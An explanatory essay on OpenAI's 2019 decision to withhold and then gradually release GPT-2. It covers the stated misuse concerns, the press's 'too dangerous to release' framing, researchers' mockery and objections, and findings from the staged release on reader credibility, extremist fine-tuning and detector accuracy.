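# OpenAI's 2019 withholding of GPT-2 and the credibility costs of AI precaution

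## What did OpenAI withhold in 2019, and what reasons did it give?

GPT-2 is a computer program that writes text. OpenAI, then a non-profit artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory in San Francisco, announced it in a blog post on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear that people would misuse it. The laboratory released a small version that day and three larger ones over the next nine months, ending with the full version in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Researchers mocked the decision from the start, and sceptics still bring it up when AI developers warn about their own systems.

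People often cite OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 in two arguments. One is about whether a warning that comes to look unnecessary makes people less likely to heed later ones. The other is about whether a precaution can have been right at the time even if the harm never came. Both depend on what OpenAI did and claimed in 2019, and people tend to remember the claim somewhat inaccurately.

### Language models, and the habit of publishing them

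A language model is a program trained to predict the next word of a text. Given an opening, it assigns a probability to each word that might follow. Software can use these probabilities to write by picking one of the likelier words, adding it to the text, and repeating the process with the longer text until there is a paragraph or a page.

The model is a neural network, made up of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that set those strengths are called parameters, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. Training gradually adjusts these numbers according to how well the model's predictions match real text, and the final values are called weights. Shevlane explains in *The Artefacts of Intelligence* that a published model is, in practice, a file of code that defines the network plus a very long list of these weights. The work is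 an Oxford doctoral dissertation that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, some of them at OpenAI.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model without asking its developer, and can also change it, usually by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of texts. OpenAI gave the example of a version of GPT-2 that its staff had fine-tuned on Amazon reviews so that they could generate a review with a given star rating in a given product category.

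In 2019 AI researchers commonly gave all this away. They published papers at conferences and uploaded the code to GitHub, a site for sharing software, which the papers' reviewers viewed favorably. When repeating the training could take weeks of computing and thousands of dollars or more, colleagues expected the weights too. The purpose was to let other people check that a model performed as its makers claimed, and build on it. Researchers did not always share everything (Google and Facebook kept some datasets to themselves), but Shevlane found that the custom took no particular account of risk to society. OpenAI had followed the custom in 2018 when it released GPT, GPT-2's predecessor. Google researchers released a comparable model, BERT, later that year.

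### GPT-2 as OpenAI described it

OpenAI's blog post of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, describes GPT-2 as a model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To find pages that people had thought worth reading, the staff used only links from Reddit, a discussion site, that had earned at least three points from other users.

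GPT-2 was built from existing methods. It was a transformer, a type of neural network that several laboratories were already using, and OpenAI called it a direct scale-up of GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. According to Shevlane, the earlier models GPT and BERT had 117 million and 345 million parameters, respectively.

With its larger scale, GPT-2 did fairly well on language tests it had not been specially trained for. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which requires working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%, against a previous record of 63.7% and a human score above 92%. On LAMBADA, which requires supplying the last word of a passage, it scored 63.2%, against a previous record of 59.2% and a human score above 95%. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-2 was still far behind specialised systems in question answering, summarisation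 and translation.

The model's writing caught the public's attention. OpenAI's staff gave it a two-sentence opening about scientists who discover a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The model's continuation named the species "Ovid's Unicorn" and introduced Dr Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz, who comes upon a valley with a natural fountain. The passage stayed on topic and in the style of a news report for several paragraphs, which earlier models could not do reliably.

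OpenAI acknowledged that it had picked its samples by hand, though it thought them fairly representative. It also reported that GPT-2 repeated itself, changed topic without warning and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The model produced reasonable samples "about 50% of the time" on subjects that were common in its training text, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*, but could do badly on technical or obscure ones. These abilities are very limited by later standards. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a model of that class from scratch at around $20. They seemed more impressive in early 2019, at least inside OpenAI. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron (a pseudonym), remembered the samples as "completely wacky stuff" compared with what earlier language programs had produced.

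### What OpenAI published and what it kept back

On 14 February OpenAI published a technical paper, the sampling code (software that generates text from the model word by word) and the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, which had 117 million parameters by OpenAI's count at the time. It withheld the three larger versions (345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters), the training data and the training code.

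OpenAI wrote that it was releasing only sampling code, but Shevlane reports that OpenAI's GitHub page contained some of the code needed for training. Both may be right, since running a network and training one both require the code that defines its structure.

The small version had as many parameters as the 2018 GPT and less than a tenth as many as the full GPT-2. Outsiders could see how the design worked and watch a weak form of it write, but they could not try or fine-tune the system that had produced the unicorn story. Because the paper explained the method, a group with enough computing power could replicate the full model by assembling similar data and training an equivalent. It would have to take on the labour and expense of doing so itself.

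OpenAI made one attempt to influence how people used the small model it released. It used a standard open-source licence and added a request that users treat GPT-2 "responsibly" and label the text they made with it. Shevlane doubts that the wording created a legal obligation and knows of no attempt to enforce it.

### The reasons: misuse, and a trial of new habits

OpenAI said that malicious people might use systems like GPT-2 to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate the writing of abusive or faked social media posts, or automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). It added that there could be other uses nobody had yet thought of.

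People already did all four by hand, but OpenAI was worried about cost. It argued that text generators, together with programs that fabricate images, audio and video, were making fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper, and that the public would have to become more sceptical of what it read online. In its paragraph on release, OpenAI summarised the concern as "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", and its argument depends mostly on the scale.

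IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* recalls the growing alarm at the time about deepfakes, synthetic recordings of people appearing to do or say things they never did, and traces OpenAI's decision to the fear of an equivalent for text. Cameron similarly told Shevlane that staff had spent 2018 trying out GPT-2 as it developed and asking each other whether they had made "deep fakes for text". Some people urged OpenAI not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron generated fake news about Theresa May and Brexit with GPT-2, found the results startlingly good and posted them to colleagues, who became more worried.

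This is thin evidence of danger. The February post contains no test of whether GPT-2 would make any of the four misuses cheaper or more effective, though the review generator comes closest. OpenAI knew that some people spread propaganda and spam, and it inferred from the quality of the samples what those people might do with such a tool. That is a sensible way to form a suspicion, which is roughly what OpenAI reported.

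The list also left out uses such as surveillance, and Shevlane suggests why. Large language models are useful for surveillance because they can sort and search text as well as write it. But GPT-2 was plainly ahead of the models anyone could already download only at writing. It was little or no better at sorting and searching, so withholding it to prevent surveillance would have made no clear difference.

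OpenAI's second reason concerned the whole field more than GPT-2 itself. It called the decision an experiment and hoped that it would serve as a case study for other AI researchers. OpenAI noted that biotechnology and computer security had long debated when to publish work that others could misuse, and it believed that AI researchers would eventually need to settle the same question. In its 2018 charter, it had already predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that several OpenAI staff helped to write that year, mostly with academics from Oxford and Cambridge, asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or abstain from publication but left the question open. A contributor to the report, by then at OpenAI, later told Shevlane that it is easy to talk about publication norms and harder to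 act on them.

Cameron stated this motive more openly than OpenAI had in the post. He said that withholding the model mattered because of possible misuse, but that it was also "a symbolic thing". The field had to start changing its habits early, "when it will seem like a big joke", or it would not be ready some years later when the matter was serious. Shevlane conducted his interviews between 2019 and 2021, after people had mocked the decision, so hindsight may have shaped Cameron's account. But the aim predates the interviews, since it appears in both the charter and the February post. OpenAI also had some success with it. A writer at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, called responsible publication the most attention-grabbing AI governance discussion of 2019 and credited OpenAI's decision with starting it.

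OpenAI chose the timing at least partly because of competition. In January 2019 a Google team published a blog post about a related model and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. Cameron and his colleagues concluded that others would soon release such systems in the usual way, and they wanted to frame the subject first.

OpenAI wrote of its decision to withhold the model that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce and publish its results. It claimed only that withholding the model would limit how many organisations could do so at first, and give the AI community more time to discuss the implications. It conceded that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing AI as a whole, because the techniques were so basic to the field. It also suggested that governments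 start monitoring the spread and effects of AI systems, and promised to discuss its strategy publicly again within six months.

### From one refusal to four releases

The February post contained no timetable. Readers could fairly conclude that the small model was all they would get, apart from that promise of further discussion, and Shevlane notes that the policy looked at first like a "partial release". OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in a May update to the post, using it to mean publishing a family of models gradually, with time after each step to study the models and the consequences of releasing them. In November, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's closing report on the episode, presented the February release as the first stage of such a process. OpenAI had not described it that way to the public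 in February, though its staff may have had further releases in mind.

The months below follow the timeline of Solaiman and colleagues.

| Date (2019) | Version released | First parameter count | Corrected count | What came with it | Versions still withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February (14th) | Small | 117 million | 124 million | Technical paper, sampling code | Medium, large, full |
| May | Medium | 345 million | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detector of GPT-2 text | Large, full |
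| August | Large | 762 million | 774 million | First edition of the report, a model agreement for sharing versions with research partners | Full |
| November | Full | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, updated report | None |

The two columns of counts differ because OpenAI's first figures for the smaller versions were slightly too low, and it corrected them during 2019. In its May update, OpenAI still listed models with 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. When it announced the August release, it called the February model 124M, the May model 355M and the new one 774M. "The 117M model" in one article is therefore the same as "the 124M model" in another. The August announcement also gives a precise figure for the full version, 1,558 million, which OpenAI continued to round to 1.5 billion.

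From May onwards, OpenAI shared the two largest versions of GPT-2 with selected partners in AI and security research before releasing them to the public, and the partners' findings informed the later releases. By November, other developers had published larger language models than GPT-2. OpenAI still followed its plan because it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

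In its February post, OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications" and said it was uncertain about the right course. The post does not contain the word "dangerous", though most people who remember GPT-2 remember it as the program that OpenAI called too dangerous to release.

The earliest dated use of the phrase "too dangerous to release" appears to be in The Guardian on 14 February, in Hern (2019), *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release*. The headline ended with the words "say creators". The discussion site Slashdot's *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release* repeated both the headline and a summary, which said OpenAI considers "the risk of malicious use so high" that it is breaking with its normal practice. OpenAI had not rated the risk that way. In its post, it described misuse as something to worry about and study.

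Other outlets published stories the same day as the Guardian, perhaps only hours apart. OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they published nothing before a set time. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, this led to the slew of reports on 14 February about an AI too dangerous for its makers to release. The email repeated the blog post's paragraph on release, including its reservations. About half of the email covered GPT-2 and half covered the ethics of releasing AI models in general, and The Next Web blames this mixture for much of the confusion. OpenAI's representatives later said they had never meant to present GPT-2 as known to be dangerous. They had not been sure that it was safe, and they were concerned about text generators as a class.

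Journalists could report the announcement without using the phrase. MIT Technology Review described the risk without judging the model in its same-day headline, *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019). The next day, Lee (2019) kept to OpenAI's own adjective in the BBC report *Researchers create 'malicious' writing AI*.

The Guardian's phrase "may be too dangerous to release" was a blunt but reasonable paraphrase of OpenAI's position, which was that people might do harm with the model, and it kept the doubt. The damage came when other outlets repeated the phrase. On 15 February, Cockburn's (2019) article in The Independent, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, dropped "may be" but still attributed the judgement to OpenAI. Nieman Lab's *A new AI fake-news generator may be “too dangerous to release”* (2019) kept the doubt but put "too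 dangerous to release" in quotation marks, as if someone at OpenAI had said it, although the site may only have been quoting The Guardian.

TechCrunch's headline of 17 February, reposted in Bailey's *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good, It’s Considered too Dangerous*, did not specify who considered the text generator too dangerous. The Week's *What makes OpenAI’s text robot ‘malicious’?* used the phrase "deemed too dangerous for public consumption". Robitzski's *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous*, a piece from the science site Futurism that the World Economic Forum republished, attributed the opinion to OpenAI, whose researchers it described as "scared it could be misused". It also quoted David Luan, OpenAI's vice president of engineering, who said "It could be that" someone with malicious intent would be able to produce high-quality fake news.

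By the time OpenAI released the full model in November, journalists were reporting as fact that the company had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. The Verge's headline was *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous to share* (2019). A few days later, the security company Sophos (2019) wrote that GPT-2's creators had "initially deemed" it too dangerous to release, and reported that OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

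## Why did so many researchers mock the decision?

Many researchers thought GPT-2 was ordinary work, so withholding it looked to them like vanity or advertising. They began joking about it within days, long before anyone could know whether people would misuse the model. A smaller round of jokes came in November, when OpenAI released the full version and headlines announced that the "too dangerous" program was out. By then critics could point out that the warning seemed to have been wrong, whereas in February they had mocked it because they didn't believe it.

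### The jokes of February and November

*AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (Vincent, 2019) described a meme that spread that month, in which researchers announced an amazing breakthrough in their own lab but said that, sadly, the results were too dangerous to share yet. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that every new human could also generate fake news and spread conspiracy theories. "Should we stop making babies then?" he asked, labelling the remark as trolling. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* reproduced his tweet and one from a user who thought OpenAI should rename itself "AIGatekeeper". Reddit users joined in, and an essay in The Gradient, an online AI magazine, included an example captioned "Classic Reddit snark".

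The best-known written send-up was *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019), by the machine-learning academic Zachary Lipton. He began deadpan, writing that OpenAI had trained a language model and announced it with a "puffy press release", and that the world had "promptly lost its mind". Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, was serious when she called the decision "Malicious BS".

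Nobody counted how many researchers agreed with those who mocked the decision. On 15 February, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) that academics in the field had responded largely but not exclusively negatively. He also said he had read many of the criticisms and had not yet found a good argument for releasing the model, so most of the jokes came before the fuller arguments.

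In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University who had interned at OpenAI in 2017, tried to explain the hostility. He thought it had a lot to do with the word "Open" in the laboratory's name, the laboratory's outsized press coverage, and its association with Elon Musk, who had already left the board. Lowe also wrote that to researchers in the field, progress feels incremental and nothing seems to work properly, so a warning about a powerful AI sounds ridiculous.

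OpenAI had also broken with custom. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* reported that no major research group was known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons before. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, had already gone further in November 2018, when it began keeping its research private by default. But it described itself approvingly as reclusive, whereas OpenAI had briefed the press.

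The second round of ridicule, which came when OpenAI released the model, was thinner. *AI deemed 'too dangerous to release' makes it out into the world* (Griffin, 2019) was a mostly serious article in The Independent about scams and extremist propaganda, and its irony was largely confined to the headline. When Slashdot linked to The Verge's report of the release, a reader joked that OpenAI had not released anything and that GPT-2 had written the story. Sophos reminded its readers of the researchers' jibes from earlier in the year. Most of this repeated the February joke, with the release as the punchline. It worked best on people who thought OpenAI had declared the model dangerous and then changed its mind.

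### Objections to the decision itself

Lipton had taken the risk of fabricated text seriously since 2015, when he trained neural networks to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he objected that OpenAI had behaved as if its technology were special. He wrote that GPT-2 was good work, but that he would expect the same kind of advance within a month or two from any of tens of equally strong laboratories, which made it unclear what OpenAI achieved by withholding its own version.

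A reader commented on the post that OpenAI had already answered this, since it hoped only to gain some time for discussion. Lipton replied that trying to address a problem was not the same as answering it convincingly.

Other defenders argued that critics were underrating the results because the method was familiar. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, made this case in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* using perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word, OpenAI reported a perplexity of 8.6 for GPT-2, against 99 for the previous best system. Zelikman put humans at roughly 1 to 2. The gain was much smaller on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, where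 GPT-2 scored 17.48, against 18.3 for the previous best. But the older model had been trained specifically on that collection and GPT-2 had not, although 2–9% of the collection overlapped with GPT-2's training text.

Lowe compared GPT-2 with his own dialogue system, whose output he had searched in late 2016 for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. He doubted that a colleague shown the unicorn story the day before the announcement would have believed a machine wrote it. Howard thought the demonstration itself was important, because showing that something can be done is often harder than the engineering. He had been warning about language models for some time, but the wider public took notice only when OpenAI showed what one could write.

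I find the defenders convincing on the quality of the model, because a propagandist does not care whether a text generator contains a new idea. But Lipton's question about withholding it remains, since others can copy an ordinary method. Zelikman expected a copy to be online within a few months, and Howard expected a delay of at least a couple of months. They disagreed with Lipton about whether such a short delay was worth having. Howard thought it was, because he did not want AI researchers to normalize surprises like "zero-days," which are computer security flaws that attackers can exploit before anyone has had time to prepare.

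Anandkumar said that OpenAI's delay had put academics at a big disadvantage, because few of them could afford to build such a model. Howard estimated the cost of training GPT-2 from OpenAI's previous model, which had taken eight graphics processors (the chips used for training) a month. GPT-2 had ten times as many parameters, so he assumed that it would need 80 processors for a month, which would cost about $50,000 at Amazon's rental prices. He doubled this to about $100,000 to allow for trial and error.

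A cost of a hundred thousand dollars would stop many university researchers but not a government. Howard thought the most likely abuser was a foreign power that already ran disinformation campaigns, and he saw no practical defence except for many people to use the same tools to detect and answer them. On this view, OpenAI was keeping GPT-2 from the defenders while the most dangerous users could buy their own model. Anandkumar made much the same point about state propaganda. Zelikman conceded it and called for strict rules on how companies use and distribute such models. He thought withholding GPT-2 at least gave lawmakers some opportunity to write them.

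The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, was more worried about the precedent. Google had published BERT less than six months earlier, and other researchers had built a great deal on it. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their work private. EFF argued that the custom of openness gave them a social reason to publish anyway, and that they might abandon the custom if a respected laboratory did. It asked OpenAI to at least give academics the full model.

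Miles Brundage, who worked on AI's social effects at OpenAI, told Vincent that the lab was "acutely aware" of the trade-off and was considering letting more people test the model. Zelikman suggested lending it to non-profits under contract for specific research. OpenAI later shared the larger versions with selected partners, and Lawfare, a website on law and national security, credited this with reducing the advantage that closed publication gives large institutions.

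EFF also disliked OpenAI's description of its decision as an "experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure is a term from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. EFF pointed out that no maker could fix the public's vulnerability to fake news, and that OpenAI had set no publication date. EFF thought the risk would grow during the wait, as powerful institutions copied the model while most people understood little about it.

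This is a good criticism of the analogy, but it does not prove that waiting was useless, since OpenAI could still use the time to study the model or warn people about it. The critics were also borrowing from computer security. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* observes that the field's concepts are especially suited to arguing for prompt and full disclosure, so anyone who applies them to AI is likely to favour release.

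Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient and a researcher at Stanford, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that secrecy makes sense for destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but not for deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, so society has to restrict access to the materials and instructions, but a deception loses much of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people then knew that photographs could be altered, whereas modern viewers have heard of Photoshop and are harder to fool. Zhang concluded that the best protection against machine-written text was to make what language models could do as widely known as possible, and he thought open models would reach people who would never read OpenAI's blog.

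Zelikman's essay was a reply to this one, and Zhang gave him comments on it. Zelikman accepted that awareness helps but doubted that it would be enough for text, because people use pictures mostly to reinforce what someone has told them, while they use language to tell each other things. He then considered how a forewarned public could respond. Websites could make users prove their identities, but users would lose their anonymity, and only about 0.1% of Twitter accounts were verified at the time. People could read only those they already trusted, but that would make online echo chambers worse. They could also write longer and more complicated posts, but that would work only until a better model learned to do the same.

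I think Zhang is right about a single fake article, which a sceptical reader can check or ignore. His argument is weaker against thousands of short comments that make an opinion look popular, because a reader who suspects some are fake still can't tell how many real people agree. His proposal was close to what OpenAI eventually did. He allowed that a small delay might be sensible for particularly dangerous deceptive technologies, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it believed GPT-2 was one of them.

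### What evidence of danger was there?

The complaint that OpenAI had not shown GPT-2 to be dangerous applied to both the decision and the announcement. Without that evidence, OpenAI would have had less reason to withhold the model or to alarm anyone about it.

Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news with AI, thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the threats. He told Vincent that people who make fake news mostly copy and paste from other stories, so the quality of the prose rarely limits them. Fluent text would not get a spammer past most filters either, because they also consider signals such as the sender's internet address and recent activity. He did not think OpenAI had "spent enough time proving it was actually dangerous". EFF similarly complained that OpenAI had published a list of general risks and nothing like a rigorous assessment. Towards Data Science's *Should I Open-Source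 My Model?* said that OpenAI should have investigated whether anyone could detect the fake text.

Zhang examined the samples and thought none was good enough for a malicious person to use directly. In the unicorn story, the animals are named after their distinctive horn but are later described as having four. He later corrected part of this criticism because he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. The right ones were much closer in quality to those OpenAI had picked by hand.

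Brundage replied that OpenAI had consulted outside experts about the risks, but he admitted that it should have distinguished more precisely between its worry about text generators in general and its claims about GPT-2. His stronger argument was that a laboratory can release a withheld model later but cannot recall one that people have already downloaded. This is a reason for caution under uncertainty, but it applies to almost any model, so OpenAI still needed a reason to single out GPT-2.

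Zelikman offered a more specific reason than OpenAI had. He worried about astroturfing, the faking of public support for a cause. During the American dispute over net neutrality (whether internet providers must treat all traffic equally), someone had sent the government large numbers of fake comments, which were easy to recognise because they followed almost the same format. People can write more varied comments, but slowly and at greater expense. GPT-2 could produce varied comments cheaply, and its trouble with long passages would not matter much because the comments could be short. Lowe thought such campaigns could work because people are heavily influenced by how many others around them seem to hold a view.

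This answers Rao's point about quality, because variety is useful to an astroturfer even when the prose is mediocre. But Zelikman had no experiment to support it. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, asked on Twitter who should assess the risk of a system whose abilities people can only discover by testing it, and how. These were fair questions, but I think the critics won this argument, because only OpenAI had the full model and could have started on an answer before the announcement.

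### Objections to the announcement

OpenAI had let some journalists try the full model before the announcement. Matt Gardner, a researcher in language processing, complained on Twitter that no researchers he knew of had seen it, and concluded that OpenAI had "intentionally" blown the story up. Brundage's claim to have consulted outside experts does not necessarily contradict Gardner, since experts can advise on misuse without using the model. EFF thought OpenAI should at least have brought the journalists together with independent experts. Without such experts, it was hard to say how advanced or frightening the model was.

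Briefing reporters under embargo is common, as The Next Web noted, but Rao thought the GPT-2 briefing had distorted the coverage because reporters prepared their stories in advance with OpenAI's account in mind. Brundage said OpenAI had told journalists that the model sometimes broke, and had hoped they would notice the failures when they tried it. Some did, he said, though perhaps fewer than OpenAI had imagined. OpenAI had also published hundreds of unselected samples and stated how many attempts each of its showcase texts had taken, which Lowe had not often seen in other papers. Researchers could check this material, but unlike the journalists, they could not try their own prompts on the full model.

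Critics who called the decision a publicity stunt went further and questioned OpenAI's motives. According to Lipton, Anandkumar accused OpenAI of using danger as clickbait. Lipton thought both sides might be partly right. OpenAI's staff often talked about AI falling into the wrong hands, and the fake articles might really have worried them. But he thought OpenAI also had a history of using its blog to win attention for immature work, often by playing up safety. His example was a New York Times story about OpenAI's finding, unsurprising to him, that an AI system given the wrong objective will learn the wrong behaviour.

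Lowe set out the reasons for suspicion. Newspapers like stories about dangerous AI, and coverage would probably bring donations to OpenAI, which was a non-profit. He admitted that outsiders could not know whether money and influence were its main motives. He believed the staff were sincere, partly because he knew many of them, so his testimony is useful but not independent. He also argued that the issues deserved attention even if OpenAI had raised them out of greed.

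Shevlane's interviews with OpenAI's staff indicate that withholding GPT-2 was unlikely to be just a publicity stunt, though they also show that OpenAI wanted attention. A critic could reasonably object to how OpenAI sought attention without thinking its worry was fake.

### The defence of GPT-2 as a rehearsal

Some people defended the decision without claiming that GPT-2 was especially dangerous. Zelikman called it a "good toy example" because the field could practise on a case with real but limited consequences and have some rules ready before a harder one arrived. He had usually favoured release and said the case had challenged his intuitions. Lowe wanted researchers to hold a workshop on release standards and draw up a safety checklist for papers. He was disappointed by the sarcasm of prominent researchers because students might copy it, as he thought he would have done as a master's student.

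The argument had some institutional support. The Partnership on AI, a group of companies and other organisations that discusses AI's effects, held an event on publishing high-stakes research and described the controversy in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*. Its research director, Peter Eckersley, told MIT Technology Review in August that the staged release had been "a useful experiment". OpenAI was a member of the Partnership, so he was not a neutral judge. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reported the objection that others could easily reproduce the work, but called it encouraging that a model's creators were taking some responsibility for it.

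Lipton also wanted a serious public conversation about the risks of machine learning. He thought a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start one, and that OpenAI had mixed promotion with a shallow discussion of the dangers. The Next Web's assessment partly supports him, because it found that researchers had argued about exaggerated press coverage instead of how to detect fake text or when to publish a model.

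Zelikman was unusually frank about the role of publicity. Under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype", he said he might have preferred a delay of a fixed number of months if he had believed lawmakers and researchers would deal with the implications in that time. He didn't believe they would, and he thought a flat refusal to release the model would have more emotional force. Lipton thought the drama spoiled the rehearsal, but Zelikman saw it as part of what made the rehearsal useful.

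## What did nine months of staged release find out?

Critics had complained in February that OpenAI had not tested how dangerous GPT-2 was. Over the next nine months OpenAI and outside researchers did some of that testing. They found that many readers believed GPT-2's news stories, that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and that detection software was too inaccurate to use on its own. They saw no clear case of anyone misusing GPT-2, and in November OpenAI released the full model.

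OpenAI gave early access to four research groups. Cornell University studied whether people fall for machine-written disinformation, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors still work after someone fine-tunes the model, while the University of Oregon looked for biases in its writing. OpenAI's main account of the findings is the November report by Solaiman and colleagues.

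### Did readers believe GPT-2's news stories?

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, the Cornell researchers, imagined a disinformation campaign in which a person writes the false opening of a news story and GPT-2 writes the rest. They described their first test in *Not Your Father's Bots*, a Foreign Affairs article that Majalla reposted. They took the first two paragraphs of a New York Times report on the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, had GPT-2 continue them 20 times, and picked the three most convincing results. In an online survey, 500 people read the two real paragraphs followed by one of these continuations or by the rest of the Times article.

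Of those who read the real article, 83% found it credible, compared with 72% for one of the three GPT-2 stories and 58% for the least believed of them. About a quarter of readers said they would share the real article on social media, and about the same proportion said they would share the least believed GPT-2 story.

These numbers probably make GPT-2 look more convincing than it was. Every reader first saw two paragraphs of genuine Times reporting, and the researchers had thrown out 17 of the 20 continuations. Even the three they kept were odd. The methodological *Appendix* (2020) to their later journal article prints them in full, and in one an ambassador objects to North Korea's "legitimate game-show celebrations". Most readers found the stories credible anyway. Kreps and McCain later wrote, in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, that people can notice mistakes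 in such a text and still conclude that it is authentic. The results may reflect how people read the news more than how well GPT-2 wrote.

The human selection also matters because OpenAI's worry in February was mostly about scale. A propagandist who has to read 20 drafts to find three good ones may still save time, but much less than one who can publish everything the model writes. The survey didn't measure the time saved, but it used a version of GPT-2 that anyone could download, so it showed what a campaign could already do in the summer of 2019.

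In October the Cornell researchers ran a test in which no one hand-picked the stories. They generated 300 stories with each of the three largest versions and used a short program to strip out advertisements, newsletter sign-ups and unfinished last sentences. The program did not reject any stories. About 200 people rated the stories from each version, and no two of them read the same story.

The credibility scores that OpenAI published in November appear to come from this survey. On a ten-point scale, the 355M version scored 6.07, the 774M version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. When the researchers compared the whole spread of ratings for each pair of versions, both larger versions did clearly better than the 355M one, but there was no significant difference between the two. With only about 200 readers per version, the test could have missed a small advantage for the full model.

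The researchers had found a similar pattern with hand-picked stories. According to *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, a summary on the American Political Science Association's website, readers rated the smallest of the three versions well below the Times, but rated the other two level with it and in one case above it.

The Cornell team found that GPT-2's articles did not change readers' views on building a wall on the American border, even when readers found them credible. In September it showed 1,506 people articles about migrants travelling towards the border. Some were real articles from the Huffington Post, the Associated Press and Fox News. The full GPT-2 had written the others by continuing the opening of one of these. Some of the GPT-2 articles carried a warning that they might contain false or machine-written material. Republicans strongly supported the wall and Democrats opposed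 it, whichever article they had read.

This result is reassuring about the effect of a single fake article. But Kreps and McCain argued in Brookings that Russian propagandists in 2016 had wanted to deepen existing divisions rather than convert people, and that a flood of dubious text might make citizens stop listening. A survey in which people read one article once can't test for either effect.

The Cornell work was only partly independent of OpenAI. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) disclosed that Kreps had paid for the research herself, OpenAI had provided early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement, and Brundage worked for OpenAI. OpenAI stood to gain if readers found GPT-2 convincing, because its caution in February would look more sensible. That is a reason for other groups to repeat the surveys, though the researchers published their questions and story texts.

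### Could extremists adapt it?

GPT-2 as released would continue an opening in a suitable tone, but Kreps and McCain noted in Majalla that a user could not easily make it argue for a particular point of view. Fine-tuning gets around this problem. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and found that the tuned models could generate synthetic propaganda for each.

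OpenAI concluded that extremist groups could misuse GPT-2 in this way. The research was firmer evidence than anything in the February announcement, because someone had now built the harmful tool and tried it. But its builders were terrorism researchers, and their success doesn't show that the propaganda would recruit anyone or that extremist groups were short of writers. Rao's objection about the quality of the prose still applies.

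The Middlebury team also ran detectors on synthetic text. The detectors had low accuracy, but the researchers thought the results could still give an expert reasonable suspicion that someone was using a text generator. This is plausible for an analyst who follows one group over many posts, because weak evidence from each post can add up. The results are much less useful to a website deciding whether to remove a single comment.

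### How well could software detect GPT-2's writing?

OpenAI built its own detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model closely related to Google's BERT, to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training data. The detector caught about 95% of the full model's text.

OpenAI considered this too low for a detector working alone. In August it had estimated that a practical system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. It would need to be that accurate because people write most posts, so even a small error rate on human writing produces many false accusations.

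Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 1% are machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It correctly flags 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 human ones, which is 49,500 posts. Only about one flag in six is correct. The same calculation at OpenAI's target accuracies gives very different results:

| Accuracy on both kinds of post | Machine-written posts flagged | Human posts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
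|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

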